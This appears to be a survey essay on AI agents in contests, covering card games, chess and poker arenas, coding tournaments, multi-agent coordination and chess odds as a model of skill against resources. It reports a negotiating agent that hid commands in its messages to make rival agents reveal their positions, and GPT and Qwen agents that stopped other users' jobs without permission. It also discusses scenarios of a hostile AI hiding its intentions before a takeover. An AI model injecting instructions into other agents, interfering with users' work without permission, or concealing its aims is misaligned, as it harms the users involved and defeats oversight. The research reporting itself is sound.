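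The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. This trick would not work on a person, just as human players don't share the fault that KataGo's attackers exploited. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put the agent in the bottom 4% of the competition, and it did not win overall because the organisers counted those ratings towards the result. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and kept its notes hidden from its opponent. It closed 81% of its deals and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

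Neither study can show whether a better model matters more than better instructions. Anthropic compared models using instructions drawn from interviews of less than ten minutes, while Vaccaro and colleagues used one small model to compare instructions that people had refined over several days. Neither study assigned styles at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones.

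### General agents before language models

Researchers held contests between general-purpose programs, such as the 2015 video-game competition, long before language models could play. *AI-Olympics* (2024) describes more demanding contests, held between 2021 and 2023, in which the same agent had to play several simulated sports against an opponent.

An older experiment shows that a program's score when tested alone can be a very poor predictor of its score among other programs. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reports tests in small worlds of nine connected cells, where one character leaves a trail of rewards and another leaves a trail of penalties. When tested alone, a simple program that moves towards the rewarding character whenever it is in an adjacent cell scored slightly above 0.5,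 compared with 0 for random movement. Three learning programs, including Q-learning, gradually approached that level.

The researchers then put these programs into the same world, along with a random one and one that could foresee where the rewards would be. The simple follower still collected a fair share. The learning programs did no better than the random one. Every extra agent multiplied the number of situations their tables had to cover. Even without the two strong rivals, they scored below 0.02 after 10,000 steps. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would do much better, which would show a difference that did not appear in their earlier test, where people and Q-learning tied.

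### Card games that nobody has seen before

Language models can compete in many different contests without being trained for each one. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, built a program that invents two-player betting games with cards, so that a model cannot have memorised the right strategy. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games. They played every deal twice, swapping seats, and were told nothing about their opponents.

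GPT-6 Astra came first, winning an average of 0.72 more chips per game than a typical entrant, but its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, came last at −2.56. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the model ranked higher overall did better, and the six exceptions could all have been due to chance.

The ranking also predicted the order of the models in games outside the original set. The rank correlation was 0.96 on ten newly generated games. On six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. This is good evidence for the contest claim, because the same models kept winning even though most of the card games and all of the later games were new to them.

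General indices predicted the ranking less well, though still quite well. Across eleven of the models, the ranking correlated at 0.75 with LMArena's popular vote. Skill at these games therefore overlaps only partly with whatever makes a model popular. Among models with equal LMArena scores, those that did better at the 50 card games tended to do better at the six later games.

The gap between the best and worst models was widest on complicated games. On the eight hardest it was 5.6 chips a game, compared with 3.3 overall, though partly because the stakes were higher. Shadarevian and colleagues worked out perfect play for 27 of the simpler games. The five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. Once two players are both close to perfect, greater general capability gives no further advantage in that game.

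Knowing how an opponent would play helped about as much as being a much better model. In a separate test, models faced opponents that followed a fixed program. They won 0.72 more chips a game when they were given a description of the program beforehand, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The estimated gain is slightly larger than the gap between first and eighth place in the tournament. Models in the tournament could not study their opponents, because each match was a single deal and they had no memory of earlier ones. The tournament therefore provides evidence mainly about contests between strangers, and little about contests against a rival that has prepared.

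### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Results from familiar games are less orderly. Google's Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform on which language models play each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the platform's first full results, for models available in February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker. To reduce the luck of the deal, the models replayed the same cards with the seats swapped. The poker column shows winnings per 100 hands, in units of the larger compulsory bet.

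| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

The language model that was best at chess in early 2026 lost money at poker. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.12, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Skill at chess and skill at poker may therefore still be related in language models.

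Particular habits may explain some of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro chose to bet in 55% of its poker hands and GPT-5.2 in 96%. In a two-player game, a player who often folds keeps losing the compulsory bets. In chess, the models had to work out which moves were legal, and a model that failed four times in a row lost the game, so the chess ratings partly measure how well a model keeps track of the board. The two models from Project Deal, which belong to the same family, still ranked in the order their developer would expect. Haiku 4.5 had a chess rating of 122, which was 114 points below Opus. That gap predicts that Opus would score about 66% against Haiku.

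The third game was Werewolf, in which eight players talk and vote, and two of them secretly work against the rest. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in both Werewolf and chess. GPT-5 mini came last in both Werewolf and poker, so a weak model was easier to identify across games than a best one.

Even within poker, a model's rank depends on how we measure success. Grok 4 won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third on winnings because it took a great deal of money from a few of them. GPT-5 mini lost far more money than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. *Poker Arena* (2026) compared seven models on nine skills over 50 tournaments, and four of the models led on at least one skill.

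Plomecka, Yan and colleagues have since expanded the platform to ten games, including bargaining and two team games, and combined the results into one rating (*Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 2026). Every game has the same total weight, however many matches the models play in it, so a quick game can't dominate the rating. But the early 2026 results suggest that adding more board games would still favour the Gemini models, and adding more card games would favour GPT-5.2.

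### Programs that compete on a model's behalf

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models write programs that play games for them, then revise the programs after each round using the results. Eight models competed in six arenas, including tank battles, poker and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. The study ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each.

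Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, followed by GPT-5 and o3. It led in three arenas but came fourth in poker. We calculated rank correlations between the ratings for all 15 pairs of arenas. All are positive, ranging from 0.19 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.61. A model's average over these six arenas should therefore correlate at about 0.74 with its result in a seventh of the same kind, according to the formula for predicting one new task from an average. That is a useful forecast, although it leaves almost half the variance unexplained.

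GPT-5 mini's results are the least consistent. Its poker programs ranked second of eight, although it was by far the worst poker player in Game Arena. Writing a good strategy once is evidently a different skill from making thousands of sound decisions at the table. In Core War, its programs ranked last against those of other models, but when Yang and colleagues had models climb a ladder of human-written programs, GPT-5 mini got further than any other model. These two results don't contradict each other, because the ladder used a different format with fixed opponents, but they show that a contest ranking can depend heavily on the opposition.

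None of the models reached the top of either ladder the researchers built. In the original test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost every round to a program written by a human expert. Those results are from 2025, and models have since become far better at programming.

The strongest models also did worse after losing a round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those immediately after a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt. Another explanation is that a loss often reflects a strong opponent or a poor program, both of which carry over into the next round. If so, extra rounds in the same tournament help the better side less than independent rounds would.

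### When every user has a separate agent

In all of these tournaments, one side's success is the other's failure. But people who share a budget or a calendar can all do well or all do badly, so it matters how well their agents do together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving a group. Either a single coordinator agent acts for everyone, or each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other.

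The 77 test scenarios covered four settings. Researchers shared a limited overnight computing budget, programmers shared the machines that check new code before a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of friends or travellers shared an order or booking. The table shows results for two Claude models in three of these settings. The first two rows give the share of the best achievable value, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

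| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, one group member made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

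Separate agents did worse than a single coordinator in every setting, and how the work was organised sometimes mattered as much as the model. With the computing budget, Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 under either arrangement, but a single Sonnet 5 coordinator did about as well as a team of separate Opus 5 agents. A company that replaced its coordinator with separate agents could lose the whole gain from buying the better model.

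The coordinator has an advantage because it sees every request in one place, but missing information explains only some of the failures. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the shared orders, users' requests were nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but often arrived after it had paid. GPT and Qwen agents also helped themselves by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Group scores were usually higher in runs with this interference, even though it hurt the users whose jobs were stopped.

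Teams of more capable models didn't always do better. When clinic patients gave all the facts in a single call, teams of Sonnet 5 agents succeeded 85% of the time and teams of Opus 5 agents 71%. In most of its failures, Opus 5 booked the patient for a later day rather than move someone else's routine visit. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message each other but could still read shared patient notes.

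Paliskara and colleagues fixed much of this without changing the model. Telling the clinic agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before hanging up raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84% under the original instructions. When they reran shared orders that Opus 5 teams had failed, 46% succeeded with no changes, and 73% succeeded when the agent could not pay until it had read its messages. Putting one agent in charge of payment made almost no difference to the orders, although a team leader helped with the computing budget.

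## When resources or chance outweigh greater skill

In most of the contests between AI systems, both sides started with equal resources. Chess players have long played games at "odds", in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The handicap at which each player scores half the points measures how large an advantage in resources offsets the difference in skill.

### An amateur against Stockfish

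In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played the chess engine Stockfish to find out how large an advantage in resources makes up for less skill. titotal's Elo rating is about 1100 and Stockfish's is about 3549, so by the Elo formula titotal has a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side.

| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
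|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
| One rook | 1 win in about 50 games |
| One knight | lost every game |

By the Elo formula, the queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal, the two bishops about 2,450 and the rook about 1,800. These figures are rough, because two wins in four games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

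titotal's plan was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces. Players usually count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. With an extra queen, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, with fewer pieces for Stockfish to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it stays in the corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

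A handicap is worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near master level, about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. He also estimates that a player rated 1400 can give a knight to one rated 1100 and have an even game. It is therefore surprising that two bishops were enough to make up a gap of 2,450 points. One explanation is that Stockfish is bad at playing from behind.

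titotal's target was an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said there was no point in discussing details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that an amateur can expect to win with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a resource advantage large enough to outweigh its intelligence. A less intelligent AI under human control might also defeat a more intelligent one, if it had enough resources. titotal accepts that the experiment can't show how large the advantage would have to be.

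### Programs trained to play with a handicap

Critics objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Its developers optimise it for normal games and, like KataGo, it doesn't set unsound traps when it is behind, even ones an amateur would fall for. titotal had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing positions that titotal would find difficult.

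Developers working with Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have since tested the objection. They first adjusted Leela's settings so that it expected weaker play from its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives the resulting program, playing without a queen, a rating of about 1800 on the Lichess website's scale for games of moderate length. titotal's rating of 1600 on that scale predicts a score of about 24% against this early version, compared with nine wins in ten against Stockfish.

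*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers next trained Leela's neural network for the task, using knight-odds games between Leela and a program that imitates strong human players. Starting without a knight, the new network then played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Another program, Komodo Dragon, had the best earlier result against grandmasters under such conditions, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Counting a draw as half a win, the new network scored 83% and Komodo Dragon 33%, a difference of about 400 rating points if their opponents were equally strong. The Lenderman match was unofficial and involved only one opponent.

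In November 2025, Leela played without one of its rooks against a group of strong players in Jerusalem, in games of 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses for Leela against opponents with an average rating of 2166. All of them were far stronger than titotal, who had beaten Stockfish about once in 50 games with the same extra rook. Leela ran on home computers, played up to a dozen games at once and moved at blitz speed, as if each game lasted only a few minutes. The players had a reason to try because they could win money.

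In 2026, Leela took on a larger handicap, playing without its queen while its opponent played without one knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 or so games, so the organisers gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) still failed to win the challenge. Only Jeffery Xiong, an elite blitz player, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14, despite a losing record on his first day.

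### How Leela wins from a losing position

Leela starts these games in a position that loses against perfect play. It can recover only if its opponent makes mistakes, so it plays to exploit weaknesses rather than to play soundly. It keeps the position complicated and avoids even exchanges, which is the opposite of titotal's plan. Against Xiong and the others, it often closed the position, leaving its opponent no clear way to win without giving back some of the extra material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

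In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that avoiding exchanges helps the side with less material against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. In Jerusalem, no human won a rook-odds game with a Lichess accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%. Kaufman explains this by saying that Leela gradually reduces its disadvantage until one serious error by the human makes the game close, and then usually wins through the human's further small errors.

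Part of this skill comes from a change to how Leela looks ahead. A program of this type searches a tree of possible moves and replies. The longer it searches, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so it eventually assumes a nearly perfect opponent. Joshi (2025) changed this in *Search-contempt*. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent must move, the program records how often it has tried each reply. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be. It still uses the full search to choose its own moves.

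For example, suppose a trap wins if the opponent makes the obvious reply and loses if the opponent finds a hidden one. After a brief search, 80% of the visits go to the obvious reply. An ordinary search eventually finds the hidden reply and rejects the trap, because it evaluates the trap against the opponent's best reply. Joshi's version keeps the 80% as its estimate of how likely the opponent is to make the obvious reply, so it gives the trap an 80% chance of winning. It therefore sets the trap if the best quiet move has only a 30% chance.

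Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen, always against the same opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, more computing eventually made Leela worse at this task. Its moves became more like those a strong program would play in a normal game, which are the wrong moves when it is a queen down against a fallible opponent. With the new search, more computing kept helping, and Leela gained about 150 rating points against people online.

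### Thinking time as a resource

Many of the most dramatic results come from blitz chess. In Whittington (2026), *Queen for Knight challenge*, a chess programmer objects that such games prove little because people easily blunder with so little time. Kaufman replies that longer games are more interesting, but that strong players are hard to recruit for them and cheating is harder to detect. He expects Leela's rating to be several hundred points lower in long games.

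Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2321 in the Jerusalem games, compared with 2909 in blitz against members of the world's top 50. This suggests that the longer time was worth about 600 points to the humans. However, the two groups of opponents were very different, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their ability. According to Leela Chess Zero, the usual gap in quality between blitz and slow chess is about 500 points, so most of the 600 may have little to do with the handicap.

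Results at knight odds fit the same pattern. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang drew four and lost six of his ten games against Leela with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. His overall record was one win, seven draws and six losses, so he won one and drew three of the other four games. In a discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman reported that Joel Benjamin beat Leela in slow games, with two wins, five draws and one loss. That same week, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to it by 8.5 points to 0.5 in blitz. Leela took only a second or two per move against Benjamin, so almost all the extra thinking time went to him.

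Preparation therefore greatly changed how much material greater skill could overcome. titotal's results measured a queen's worth against a program that nobody had prepared for such games, and anyone relying on them would have greatly underestimated the resources needed to beat a more skilled opponent. Leela may also get better at odds play, since the version that played Xiong used a network trained for rook odds rather than for the handicap in those games.

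But titotal's more general claim holds. Elite players can still beat Leela when it gives up a queen for a knight, and Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook. With a large enough handicap, the side with more resources wins if it is good enough to use them.

### Whether the wider world favours skill more

In chess, both players see the whole board, know all the rules and take turns. titotal accepts that hidden information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. Generals have won battles against much larger armies. Speed could also matter, because outside chess a faster agent doesn't have to wait for its opponent to move.

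The number of possible actions also seems to matter. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw with any AI, because perfect play is easy to learn. Chess leaves much more room for skill, and the real world presumably leaves more still. But having more possible actions doesn't make it easier to know which ones will work. A chess program can calculate the consequences of a move, whereas an inventor often has to build something and test it, which takes materials, time and usually other people's help. Weaker parties can also ally against a more capable one because they fear it.

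Inventions and alliances matter most because they let an agent turn skill into resources. A chess player who starts without a queen can get one back only by moving a pawn all the way across the board, but a company that starts with little money and a better product can become richer than its rival. The result of a real contest may therefore depend heavily on how long the more capable side can grow before the other side resists.

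titotal's example assumes that people discover the hostile AI while it still relies on them for electricity and servers, and the world's armies can unite against it. One reader objected that an intelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. Another pointed to strategy video games, where designers give the computer extra resources at high difficulty levels and human players still reliably beat it. That shows that a resource advantage can fail, but like titotal's games against Stockfish, it may mainly show that the losing program was weak. Chess can't settle this dispute, because it is mostly about how large the AI's handicap would be when the fight began.

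### Forecasting and controlling chaos

Skill may also count for less when tiny differences decide what happens. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. If the player is slightly wrong about the ball's position, the curved edge of a disk sends it off at a slightly wrong angle, and the error grows on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5/2, or 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces, and the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

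In such a system, better measurement extends predictions only slightly. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine. Heninger concludes that even a superintelligence could predict only a short way ahead, and that agents who can't predict a system can't plan to do consistently well in it.

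Heninger also grants that some people are much better at pinball than others. Experts catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it safely, so they rarely have to predict a chaotic path. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Gwern argues that this concession defeats Heninger's conclusion, since experts can keep a ball in play for days. On this view, an agent with quick reactions doesn't need long forecasts. Control systems in experimental fusion reactors hold plasma in place by correcting its chaotic motion very quickly. Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

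*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos, if sound, would also rule out human planning. People can't forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead, but they can still prepare for rain by building roofs. According to the essay, the important question is whether people have already found most of the world's useful regularities, and there is no good reason to assume they have.

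These replies show that unpredictability doesn't put a general limit on what an agent can achieve, but whether they apply depends on what the agent can do. Controlling a chaotic system requires continued access to it, and often quick reactions. A person who can only bet on where the ball will be after 20 bounces gains nothing from being good with the flippers. A rival with access to the machine could also undo each correction. Greater intelligence helps least when an agent has to bet in advance on a single chaotic event that it can't influence.

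### How often the better team wins

Sports results show how much chance can matter even when skilled people are trying to control the outcome. In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) used about ten years of betting odds to estimate the strength of every team in four North American leagues, then simulated games between randomly chosen teams. The first column of figures gives the better team's median chance of winning without a home advantage. The second gives the home team's chance of winning when the teams are equally good.

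| League | Better team wins | Home team wins |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 67% | 62% |
| American football (NFL) | 64% | 59% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 57% | 56% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 56% | 54% |

In hockey and baseball, home advantage is nearly as large as the typical difference in strength between two teams. A longer series makes the better team more likely to win. If games are independent, a basketball team with a 67% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series about 83% of the time, while a baseball team with a 56% chance wins about 63% of the time. Lopez and colleagues calculate that baseball would need series of about 75 games for its playoffs to favour the best teams as strongly as basketball's do.

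These percentages reflect both luck and how closely matched professional teams are, since all of them are very good. The leagues also narrow the gaps by letting weak teams choose first among new players. An amateur team would have almost no chance against any of them. The figures are therefore a better guide to contests between near equals, such as rival companies or the leading AI models, than to contests between opponents of very different ability.

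Even a team that is the favourite against every rival often fails to finish first. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the strongest team ends the season with the best record about 45% of the time in the NBA and 30% to 32% of the time in the other three leagues. Its model assumes that the weaker side has the same chance of an upset in every game.
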